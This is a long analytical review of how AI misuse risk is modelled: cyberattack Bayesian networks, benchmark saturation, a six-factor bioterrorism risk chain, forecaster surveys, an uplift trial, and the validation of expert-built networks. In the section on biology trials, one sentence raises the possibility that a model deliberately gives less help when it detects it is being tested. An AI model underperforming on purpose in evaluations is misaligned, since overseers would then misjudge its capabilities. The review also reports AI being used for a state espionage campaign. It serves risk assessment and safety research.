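Bad advice from AI could make an attack fail, but an experienced group would probably notice and stop using the tool, so it is hard to see how AI could lower harm for long. The researchers accept that elite attackers could limit the damage from bad advice. A real case also fits the prediction badly. According to the Berkeley paper by Jackson and colleagues, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in a large espionage campaign. One campaign can't show whether espionage as a whole became more harmful, and this group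 may have been less skilled than the one in the scenario, but it evidently found that AI helped more than it hindered.

### The Berkeley threshold proposal

The SaferAI networks start from particular attacks, whereas Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley start from the threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable. They ask what an analyst would have to measure to know that an AI model had crossed it. Their sample threshold is crossed if AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, or causes a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. They admit that this wording is still vague. They propose breaking the threshold into variables, connecting these in a Bayesian network, and calculating the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

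Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with phishing. Their network links features of the attack, such as the quality of the AI's writing, with defences such as email filters. Its final node represents whether an employee opens a malicious email. They call the network illustrative, and they didn't elicit probabilities for it or report a risk estimate from it. They conclude that no standard method yet exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities, so the example shows how someone might draw such a network but not whether it would work.

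The modellers collected evidence that could inform the networks' probability tables. In one experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54 per cent of people clicked on a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written automatically. The rate was about the same for emails written by human experts and 12 per cent for ordinary phishing emails. In the same study, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 per cent of phishing emails with no false alarms.

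These two results show how much defences matter. If a filter stopped 97.25 per cent of the AI-written emails and people clicked on 54 per cent of the rest, only 1.5 per cent of all the emails would succeed. This assumes that every company uses such a filter and that the emails it misses are no more convincing than the others, and neither is likely. But a Bayesian network that left out defences would put the success rate at 54 per cent. SaferAI's networks include the defences that existed in the baseline period but not improvements that defenders make in response to AI.

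Other figures are harder to use. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. The comparison starts more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have caused all of the growth, and the totals don't show how much it did cause.

Even a complete network wouldn't determine where the threshold should be. Jackson and colleagues call this a societal question, not a statistical one. A few companies have published numbers. The AI developer Magic, for example, uses a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. SaferAI's results are mostly average losses per year, which can't be compared directly with a limit on the size of a single event.

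Jackson and colleagues, who include members of both teams, write in their workshop paper that models covering only some scenarios may give a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can show that AI has crossed a threshold, but not that it is still below one, which is what developers usually need to show when they want to release a model.

### Scores since October 2025

One of the two benchmarks, Cybench, soon became too easy for the best AI models. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 35 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89 per cent of these at the first attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Mythos Preview both solved all of them. Anthropic considered the benchmark no longer informative enough about the best models.

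Scores depend on how the testers run the benchmark. *CT0* (2026) reports that the best system solved 28 of 33 Cybench tasks, with up to three attempts at each. When the testers divided the tasks into 171 smaller ones and allowed a single attempt with a small budget, the strongest comparison model solved only 56 per cent. An analyst updating a network therefore has to use scores from the same test conditions that the experts had in mind.

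No newer score for BountyBench seems to be available, and SaferAI doesn't appear to have published revised networks. Today's AI therefore matches neither of the two published levels. The factors linked to Cybench should move to the saturated level, but the right level for those linked to BountyBench is unknown. In the March 2025 pilot, experts gave an attacker using a model that solved all of Cybench a 40 to 65 per cent chance of success at the malicious software step, up from 25 per cent. Their estimates imply that an attacker with unrestricted use of Opus 4.6 would already have that chance.

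A benchmark also stops distinguishing between models once they can complete it. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview have the same Cybench score, so a network that uses only this score would give them the same risk. Yet Mythos Preview had substantially better cyber abilities than any other model in independent tests, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). The model solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level exercises from the UK AI Security Institute. No model could solve any of them a year earlier.

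Switching to another benchmark may not help for long. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists the best scores reported by August 2026, including 93 on CVE-Bench and 84 on CyberGym, two of the benchmarks that SaferAI had considered. Scores on ExploitGym have more room to rise, since the best was 35 even when the model had six hours.

Criminals may not have access to the models that score highly. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview, before others could use anything comparable, so that they could strengthen their defences. SaferAI's researchers had left new defences out of their networks because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but in this case some defenders had the model first. Their advantage may be short, because the UK AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models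 performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier.

Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues generally agreed that updates should follow new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not just a fixed schedule. By that standard, the nine networks were due for revision within months of publication.

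Incidents are less useful for choosing new values. According to the Berkeley paper, in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. That is a reason to question the language model's low estimates for attempts per attacker, but one very active criminal is weak evidence about the average. Reports of attacks in 2026 have the same limitation. Incident records also seldom include failed attacks, and a rise in recorded attacks could just mean that companies are reporting a larger share of them.

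### From benchmark tasks to real attacks

Many steps in an attack involve little technical puzzle-solving. The researchers found the largest uplift for phishing, though they acknowledge that neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The language model's explanation for this uplift was that AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. That is reasonable, but it comes from general knowledge about AI and not from the benchmark scores, so a higher score would be a poor guide to how much the risk from phishing had grown.

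The ranking of tasks by difficulty is also uncertain. Cybench's ranking uses the fastest team's time, which can be long because a puzzle is tedious rather than hard. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so its ranking combines four rankings made by language models, and one expert checked some of the tasks. AI models sometimes solve a hard task but fail easier ones, and the analyst then has to decide which level the model belongs to.

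The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. The researchers don't know whether this is because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks or just because the five tasks chosen from it cover a wider range of difficulty.

Real attacks also require an AI system to combine many skills over a long period. *How good is Mythos?* quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that even its expert-level exercises "only test specific skills in isolation". The institute therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of them, completing all 32 steps in at least one of ten attempts. A later version was the first to solve both of the institute's ranges, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). These tests are closer to what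 the Bayesian networks try to represent, but they don't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how much damage it would do.

SaferAI's researchers agree that it would be better to measure directly how much AI helps attackers. But they point out that such experiments are expensive and sometimes impossible, since nobody can run a realistic trial with elite state hackers. Experiments also can't test AI that doesn't exist yet, whereas experts can use a benchmark to estimate the effects of future models.

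The last argument is the strongest, but for Cybench the advantage lasted only about four months, from the October 2025 simulations to the release of Opus 4.6. But a model that solves the whole benchmark now exists, so uplift studies could check the estimated probability of success at a few steps. They couldn't check the number of attackers, their attempts or the damage, the estimates on which the people and the language model disagreed most.

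## The published biological models

Nobody appears to have published a Bayesian network for the biological misuse of AI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closest, multiplying a chain of six factors to estimate the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. Other work includes a large survey of forecasters and an attempt by Anterola and colleagues to set a biological threshold, which did not produce a number. All three depend on expert judgement even more than the cyber models do, because there are hardly any past attacks of this kind to learn from.

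### A chain of six factors

Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. By a lone attacker he means one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist group, and by an epidemic he means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so he suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. These are his factors:

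| Factor | Main evidence | Change in the main AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money to try | US figures on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world | None |
| Chance of success in the laboratory | Surveys of experts, error rates in other technical work | Higher for everyone |
| Chance of success outside the laboratory | Past terrorist plots and other crimes, a survey | None |
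| Chance that such a person tries in a given year | Past plots, assassination attempts, surveys of extreme beliefs | Doubled for people without a relevant doctorate |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | Private conversations with experts, a 2016 review | None |
| Deaths if it does | Records of natural pandemics | None |

Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else, then adds the results. Grouping people by education allows the model to account for one shared cause of ability and intent. In a Bayesian network, education would be a parent of both.

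The model also conditions its success rates correctly. Its third factor is the chance that people who would succeed inside the laboratory would also succeed outside it. Such people are probably unusually capable or determined, so Righetti raised his estimate for them above the rate for the general population. He did this by judgement, without a formal correlation, to keep the model easy to follow.

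He found intent the hardest factor to estimate. For people with relevant doctorates, his 90 per cent range runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year. Official records miss plots that the police never publicised or that the plotters abandoned, and terrorist methods come in waves. Some experts and forecasters gave such high answers that he suspected they had misread the question, so he relied more on comparisons with other kinds of violence. That may well be right, but it means one person's choice between conflicting sources had a large effect on the result.

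### What the AI scenario adds

The main scenario has two conditions. First, in a trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who can complete a demanding laboratory task within three months is 10 percentage points higher with AI, for example 11 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Second, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of judges scores as satisfactory. The scenario includes no new safeguards, because Righetti wants to show decision-makers what safeguards would be worth.

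Under these conditions, he estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 per cent (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4 per cent) to about 1.0 per cent (0.15 to 13 per cent). Annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. In a second scenario, where AI also helps to discover dangerous new pathogens, the probability is 1.3 per cent. Annual deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because the epidemics would be worse.

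The trial result determines only one of the numbers that change. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the laboratory success rate of people with doctorates, and that easier attacks would tempt more people without doctorates to try. The second condition, satisfactory plans, doesn't change any number in the risk model. He reasons that the newly capable people would be less exceptional than those who can succeed today, and that AI's help with planning roughly offsets this. The results don't show how much risk an AI model that met only the first condition would add.

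The number of capable people rises elevenfold in the main scenario, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Ability and intent also reinforce each other, though an uplift trial can measure only ability. The model gives fewer than 10,000 deaths a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate is raised to 10 per cent, fewer than 33,000 if only their rate of attempts is raised to one per million, and more than 100,000 if both are raised.

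### Why the printed numbers don't multiply

Multiplying the printed probability of an epidemic, 0.15 per cent, by the printed 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti's printed result is 2,000. The difference comes from his 100,000 Monte Carlo simulations, which mostly used lognormal distributions, a type with a long tail of high values. His results are medians, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the range, but some of his printed inputs seem to be means.

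The number of deaths is one of these, with a 90 per cent range of 100,000 to 10 million. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, so the printed 2.5 million must be close to the mean. Multiplying a median by a mean doesn't give the median of the product.

The figures for the three groups also don't sum to the printed totals. The numbers of capable people sum to 171,000, but the printed total is 89,000, apparently because the group figures are means and the total is a median. The annual chances of an attack are 0.35, 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, which sum to 0.5 per cent, but the printed total is 1 per cent. These group figures look like medians, and for skewed quantities the median of a sum is usually higher than the sum of the medians. Two inputs have different values in different tables, and one row labelled as the chance of being stopped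 contains the chance of success.

The choice between median and mean matters a great deal for policy. Righetti calls his results "expected deaths", but they are medians, and expected harm is a mean. If his results are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times their medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 60,000 in the main scenario. The uplift would then be about 50,000 deaths a year, instead of the 12,000 (worth about 100 billion dollars) that he reports.

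He also compares the uplift with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the definition doesn't include a probability, and almost any epidemic in the model would meet it, with or without AI. AI changes how often an epidemic might happen, and somebody still has to decide what frequency is too high.

### What the reviewers estimated

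In March and April 2025, six experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of forecasting) reviewed a draft of the report and made their own estimates. Righetti suggested that they spend about five hours on the task. They gave a range for every factor, saw what the model implied, and could then depart from it in a final overall judgement. Afterwards they saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. These are the medians, with the 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

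| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | Six experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual probability, main scenario | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Annual deaths, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Annual deaths, main scenario | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

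The report shows the superforecasters' own medians only in charts. Their baseline medians were probably lower than the experts', since adding the superforecasters' estimates halved the median probability.

The reviewers expected less uplift than Righetti did. Their median probability tripled, while his rose sevenfold. Their median number of deaths rose by only 40 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a tripled probability, possibly because the median for each question can come from a different person, so the medians don't have to be consistent with each other.

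The overall similarity is weak support for the model because the reviewers had read Righetti's numbers and reasons first, and Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored their estimates. The medians also hide large differences between reviewers, whose 90 per cent ranges for the same factor sometimes didn't overlap. Several argued that scientific training makes people less likely to become terrorists, for example because scientists earn more, while others argued the opposite. Five doubted that the third factor was useful, and one found success inside and outside the laboratory "too intertwined" to estimate separately. One reviewer thought AI would have an even stronger effect than others expected, while another didn't believe it could solve a lone attacker's technical problems at all.

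### The forecasters' survey

Some of Righetti's evidence came from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which didn't show participants his estimates. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their answers would change if language models reached certain abilities, or if governments and companies adopted various safeguards.

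According to the study's abstract, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 per cent a year. This rose to 1.5 per cent if language models had several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. Anterola and colleagues report that by April 2026 the best model scored about 52 per cent on a leading virology test, against about 22 per cent for human experts. The 1.5 per cent forecast assumed several abilities at once, and a good test score is only one of them, so the figure should not be read as today's risk.

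Righetti notes that his baseline of 0.15 per cent is close to the survey's 0.3 per cent, and suggests that his is lower because he excludes laboratory accidents. But the survey counted only epidemics with at least ten times as many deaths as his minimum, which should have made its figure lower. The two sources also aren't independent, because he used the survey's answers to estimate several of his factors, and the institute chose his superforecasters from among its best respondents.

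The survey asked experts about the outcome directly, so they didn't have to multiply a chain of probabilities, but its median doesn't show why they expect a fivefold increase. Righetti's model shows the reasons behind his own estimate. His 11 reviewers answered both kinds of question, so we can see where their overall views differ from what their own inputs imply. Several reviewers changed the model's result, though not by much on average.

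### What a laboratory trial can measure

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review of the evidence, concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk and that many studies were speculative or used immature methods. It called for more rigorous tests. Since then, researchers have run a randomised trial large enough to compare with experts' predictions.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, all novices, had eight weeks to complete three basic molecular biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some of which lacked their usual biological safeguards. In the internet group, 6.6 per cent completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent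 in the AI group. If the groups were nearly equal in size, that is five people in the internet group and four in the AI group.

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI slightly helped or slightly hindered participants. By a standard approximation, the data are consistent with any true difference from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. That makes an uplift of 10 points, the size in Righetti's scenario, unlikely for these tasks and models. But an AI system that doubled the success rate could easily have produced the same result.

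Seventy-seven forecasters predicted the results before they came out, which is about as close as anyone has come to a calibration question on AI uplift. Their median predictions were 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. Superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 per cent. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. The virologists overestimated novices in general, but they may have been less wrong about the effect of AI, since their medians imply that it would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

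These errors are a reason for caution about Righetti's second factor, which relies on similar experts. But the trial's result can't replace that factor's value. The participants received all the materials they needed and had eight weeks, and their tasks were only part of the laboratory work an attacker would have to do. Righetti estimates that most unaided successes by graduates would come from people who persist for a year or more, and a short trial can't capture those successes. The trial also didn't measure the other five factors, and its result is out of date because AI companies have replaced the models of 2025 several times since.

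The forecasters mostly took the result as mildly reassuring. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the probability of a major outbreak caused by humans in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 per cent of the internet group did, their median estimate would be 0.7 per cent, roughly double the original 0.3 per cent.

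Righetti expects much more harm than the forecasters did from a smaller rise in laboratory success. In his model, an increase of 10 percentage points contributes to a sevenfold rise, while the forecasters expected a 20-point gap to go with about a twofold rise. His scenario also includes other changes, and the forecasters' total includes accidents, which might not become more common if novices were better informed. Even so, the difference suggests that experts could agree on a trial's result and still disagree severalfold about the risk it implies.

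Other tests measure things even less closely related to the model's factors. A 2024 RAND study found no significant difference in how workable experts judged attack plans made with and without language models. Anthropic's trials compare the quality of laboratory procedures written with and without its models. According to Anterola and colleagues, the improvement was 1.82 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the company gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. A model might also have given less help than it could if it detected that it was being tested.

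Even a reliable score of 2 wouldn't mean that AI doubles an attacker's chance of success. A plan can score twice as well and still fail, or a small correction can make a hopeless plan workable. SecureBio helped to create the virology test, and its *2025 in Review* describes the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk as an open question.

Experts disagree most about how far practical skill protects against misuse. Many biologists believe that laboratory work requires knowledge that people can gain only through experience. Anterola and colleagues cite Brent and McKelvey, who argued in 2025 that AI can already guide users through much of this work. The Active Site trial supports the biologists' view for novices using 2025 models, but it can't show how long the barrier will last. The forecasters expected it to last for years. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate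 in a repeat of the trial was 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030.

### Why there is no threshold yet

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to find a minimum biological threshold that all the leading AI companies could share. They divided an attack into six stages and applied the method of Murray and colleagues. In their cyber section, they assigned illustrative values and calculated harm in dollars. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too limited and did not estimate the number of attacks, the chance of success or the harm.

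Their main reason is that there have been effectively no successful sophisticated biological attacks in modern times. A cyber expert can compare an estimate with breach reports and tests on real systems, but a biologist has to imagine what an attacker would achieve. Better elicitation could make such estimates, including Righetti's, more careful, but nobody could check them against outcomes.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that several organisations have asked experts about hypothetical biological attacks, but they think no single exercise covers the whole attack, gives a probability for each stage, measures these against an explicit baseline, and is accepted by all the companies. The RAND study had a baseline but scored whole plans rather than each stage. Anthropic's trials cover more of the process, but only in the laboratory, and outsiders can't repeat them. The cyber study estimated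 each step, but for cyberattacks.

They also looked for a test score to base the estimates on. No existing test covers the whole attack, is widely accepted and is still hard enough for the best models. Language models score near the maximum on some tests of biological knowledge, and some stages of an attack have no agreed test.

They do describe the threshold they would like. An AI model would cross it if the simulated increase in the chance of a successful attack exceeded a ratio fixed in advance, such as 2, at the 90th percentile of the results. The increase would also have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back because, they argue, large gains at other stages would hardly affect the chance of success.

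That argument is only partly right. In a chain of stages, raising any stage's probability by a given proportion raises the overall probability by the same proportion. A stage therefore stops mattering only when its probability is already close to 1, and a near-perfect score on a knowledge test doesn't establish that. Because the proposed threshold is a ratio, the extra condition could exclude increases that do double the risk. The structure is also uncertain. Where attackers can choose between several routes, treating the stage as a single bottleneck understates their chance of success, and Anterola and colleagues leave open how often this applies.

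The missing elicitation may come from a European project. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. The group will hold workshops and produce risk models, scenarios, thresholds and tests over three years. SaferAI leads the risk modelling, according to Anterola and colleagues, and SecureBio (2026) is developing the biological tests. The announcements published so far describe only plans. GovAI is a subcontractor, so the project brings together the organisations behind the cyber networks and the six-factor chain. This should help combine the two approaches, but it leaves fewer experienced modellers outside the project to criticise the result.

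### What the authors withhold

Biological models can't be as open as their advocates would like, because publishing the reasons behind a probability may be dangerous. Righetti publishes his factors, ranges and an online version of the model, but he leaves out which pathogens he has in mind and some of the discussion of how an attack would proceed. His fifth factor, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, has the shortest public explanation. He based this estimate largely on private conversations and offers further details to some decision-makers on request.

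Outsiders can still check a lot. They can look up the number of science graduates and the death tolls of past pandemics, repeat the arithmetic and enter their own values. For example, the three probabilities printed for the parts of the fifth factor multiply to 16 per cent, which Righetti gives as about 20. Outsiders can also work out that halving this factor would halve the final risk. But they can't judge whether 20 per cent is a good estimate, because they can't see the evidence for it.

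Private evidence affects other factors too. Righetti compared his number of potential attackers with unpublished work by a consultancy, and some survey respondents based their answers on confidential tests of existing defences. He also suggests that governments may have better data on intent. An expert with access to such material may give a very different answer from the rest of the panel, and an outsider can't tell whether that expert knows more or is mistaken. The report names the reviewers but not who gave which estimate, so readers can't check whether the estimates vary with the reviewers' backgrounds.

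A full Bayesian network would make this problem worse. Righetti's chain has at most one sensitive explanation per factor, whereas a network with a table for every stage would need reasons for dozens of entries, and the most informative reasons would often be the least suitable to publish. The network's developers could publish the diagram and the numbers but show the reasons only to a few trusted reviewers. The reviewers could then say publicly which entries they would change and by how much, without revealing why.

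## How such models have been checked in other fields

Experts can review a Bayesian network against their own beliefs, but validation checks whether it agrees with the world, usually by comparing its predictions with what happened. When outcomes are scarce, validation needs a broader definition. *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013) defines a valid model as one that correctly describes both a system's output and the mechanism that produces it. An analyst can look for errors in the mechanism without waiting for outcomes.

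Checking a model's mechanism matters even when there is plenty of outcome data, because errors within the model can cancel out. Suppose two steps of an attack have true probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, but a network gives them 0.25 and 0.8. The probability of completing both steps is 0.2 either way, so comparing overall results would not reveal the errors. A defender who relied on the network would still be wrong about how often attacks fail at each step.

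### Seven kinds of validity

Pitchforth and Mengersen developed their framework while building a network to model how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. They borrowed it from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, which has a similar problem because nobody can observe intelligence directly. Psychologists support an intelligence test with indirect evidence, for example that people with higher scores also get better school grades. Applied to the airport network, the seven kinds of validity lead to questions like these:

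| Kind of validity | A question for a reviewer | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the network fit into published research on terminals, wayfinding and security? | Literature |
| Face | Do the nodes, arrows and probabilities look right to people who know airports? | Expert opinion |
| Content | Does it include every factor that regulators consider important, and every state each factor can take? | Literature and expert opinion |
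| Concurrent | Do the parts it shares with a customer satisfaction network for the same airport behave in the same way? | A related network, preferably built from data |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems, such as cargo passing through a seaport? | Models of similar systems |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of other systems, such as pupils' progress through school? | Models of other systems, or expert opinion |
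| Predictive | Does it correctly predict how long passengers take? | Outcome data |

Only predictive validity requires outcome data, but Pitchforth and Mengersen think analysts can partly test it without any. One way is to set the network's inputs to extreme values for which the right answer is obvious. If no passengers arrive, for instance, a network modelling an airport should give a 100 per cent probability that the airport processes none. A network could pass this test with most of its probabilities wrong by a factor of ten, so calling the test "predictive" seems too strong. But it would have exposed the mistake in Murray and colleagues' AND formula, which gives an attacker who meets none of the requirements a 100 per cent chance of success.

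Pitchforth and Mengersen consider face validity the weakest kind, although it is among the most commonly tested. Experts rarely disagree with a network that contains their own judgements. A better test is to have one group of experts build the network and another review it, though this would be difficult for AI misuse because few experts are available. A harder test is to show the reviewers several plausible versions of the network and ask which is the real one. If they can't tell, their knowledge probably doesn't support the details that distinguish it from the others.

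According to Pitchforth and Mengersen, no single test settles whether a network is valid, so reviewers should weigh all the results together. This works only if the tests are independent of each other. Two models may agree because their builders read the same papers or consulted the same experts. Righetti's estimate of the baseline risk of an epidemic, for example, draws on a survey of forecasters, so agreement between the two is weak support for either. Pitchforth and Mengersen illustrate their framework with examples rather than results, so there is no evidence yet that networks that pass more tests are more accurate.

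### Measuring accuracy

Where outcomes are known, the simplest measure is the error rate, the share of cases in which the network's most probable answer is wrong. It ignores how confident the network was. Van der Gaag and Renooij (2003), in *Probabilistic Networks as Probabilistic Forecasters*, show why this matters, using three patients assessed with their network for oesophageal cancer. The network gives a probability to each of six stages, from I to IVB, and they compare these probabilities with the stage in the patient's medical record.

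They recommend the Brier score, which uses all the probabilities. If the network gives the six stages the probabilities p₁ to p₆, the score for one patient is:

Brier score = (p₁ − s₁)² + (p₂ − s₂)² + … + (p₆ − s₆)²

Here s is 1 for the recorded stage and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong stage scores 2. (For yes-or-no questions, researchers often count only one of the two outcomes, so the worst score is 1.) These are the results for the three patients:

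| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded stage | IVA | III | III |
| Network's most probable stage | IVA | III | IIA |
| Probability of the most probable stage | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Probability of the recorded stage | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Counted as | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

The forecasts for patients 1 and 2 are equally good by error rate, although the second was little more than a guess among three stages. The forecast for patient 3 is worse than the one for patient 2 by error rate, but slightly better by Brier score.

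Over 156 patients, the network's average Brier score was 0.29. Giving every stage the same probability would have scored 0.83, and using the overall stage frequencies in the hospital's records for every patient would have scored 0.76. The network predicted the correct stage for 85 per cent of the patients, compared with the 30 per cent that would have been correct if it had always predicted stage III, the most common.

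Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a network gives 50 patients a probability of about 0.8 of having a certain condition, about 40 of them should have it. Good calibration isn't enough, since a forecaster who gives every patient the overall frequency is well calibrated but doesn't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Testing calibration also takes many cases. With only ten patients at 0.8, it would be unsurprising for anywhere from six to ten to have the condition.

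For models of expected harm, calibration matters more than the error rate. The Brier score is a poor guide when the probability is very small. If an event has a probability of 0.001 a year, a forecaster who says 0.01 overestimates the expected harm tenfold, but this worsens their average Brier score by less than 0.0002.

### A cancer network that failed its first test

The test of the oesophageal cancer network is one of the best documented for a network built on expert judgement. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (Van der Gaag et al., 2002) describes the network, whose 39 variables required 900 probabilities. Two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute gave 659 of these directly, and the researchers calculated the other 241 from the specialists' statements about how one group of patients differed from another. Nearly half of the 900 were 0 or 1, partly because the definitions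 of the cancer's stages fix many of them.

The team also had the hospital's records of 156 patients. These were too few to set most of the probabilities reliably, so the team used them to test the network instead. The data weren't fully independent, because the two specialists and their colleagues had treated these patients. But the records dated from 1978 to 1985, and the specialists were unlikely to remember them in enough detail to affect the test.

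The researchers began with the individual probabilities. They could estimate 368 of the 900 from the records, and for each they calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval:

p ± 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

In this formula, p is the frequency in the records and n is the number of patients it is based on. The specialists' figure fell within the interval for 250 of the 368 probabilities, or 68 per cent. If all their figures had been exactly right, about 95 per cent should have fallen within it. The 68 per cent is only a rough measure of how good the specialists' estimates were. Many of the intervals were wide enough to include estimates that were far off, and one based on five patients ran from 0.17 to 1. But the formula is too strict when a feature never appears in the records, because the interval then has no width and even an estimate of 0.01 counts as a miss.

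A smaller test is more relevant to AI misuse because it checked how well experts judge differences, and uplift is a difference from a baseline. The specialists had compared groups of patients, saying for example that patients with one shape of tumour were 10 per cent worse off than patients with another. Van der Gaag's team could check 23 of these statements, and the records supported both the direction and the size of the difference for only nine. For four others, the records fitted a weaker difference or one in the opposite direction. Many of the comparisons involved very few patients, so the team drew no firm conclusion, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts judge differences better than they judge levels.

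The team then tested the whole network by entering each patient's symptoms and test results and comparing the most probable stage with the recorded one. It was right for 80 of the 156 patients, or 51 per cent. After the team corrected the data and revised the network, it was right for about 85 per cent. Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Model for Staging of Oesophageal Carcinoma*, give the results by stage for a slightly different version:

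| Recorded stage | Correct in the first test | Correct after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| IIA | 34 of 37 | 37 of 38 |
| IIB | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| III | 24 of 44 | 34 of 47 |
| IVA | 6 of 42 | 38 of 39 |
| IVB | 14 of 25 | 23 of 26 |
| All | 80 of 156 (51%) | 134 of 156 (86%) |

More than half of the improvement came from stage IVA. Many records showed whether the cancer had spread to certain lymph nodes but not which test had been used. The network's only test for one group of these nodes was a recently introduced surgical procedure that few of the patients could have had. The researchers added three variables for other tests. They also found that ten patients had the wrong stage in their records, and that some records combined findings from before surgery with a stage doctors determined afterwards.

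The two specialists had helped choose the variables, but the team found the missing tests only when it entered real cases. Expert review alone might never have found them. But the hospital's records caused many of the mismatches, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the network is wrong.

The 85 per cent is probably too favourable. The team used the same 156 patients to find the faults and to measure the improvement, and there was no later test on new patients. They checked the records of all the patients, including those the network had already staged correctly, which avoids the bias of correcting only its failures. Van der Gaag and colleagues also acknowledge that they entered some findings without allowing for errors in the underlying tests, and that this probably made the network look slightly better than it was.

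Van der Gaag and Renooij, in *On the Evaluation of Probabilistic Networks*, went on to examine the three important variables between the test results and the final stage: how deeply the tumour has grown, whether it has spread to the lymph nodes, and whether it has spread through the blood. For one patient recorded as stage IVA, the network's most probable stage was III. Stage IVA requires spread to distant lymph nodes, and the network gave this a probability of only 0.32. The check therefore located the error at a particular point in the network, which the error rate can't do. However, the recorded values of these three variables were themselves the doctors' best guesses, so the check is less objective than it sounds.

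### Rivers and the seabed

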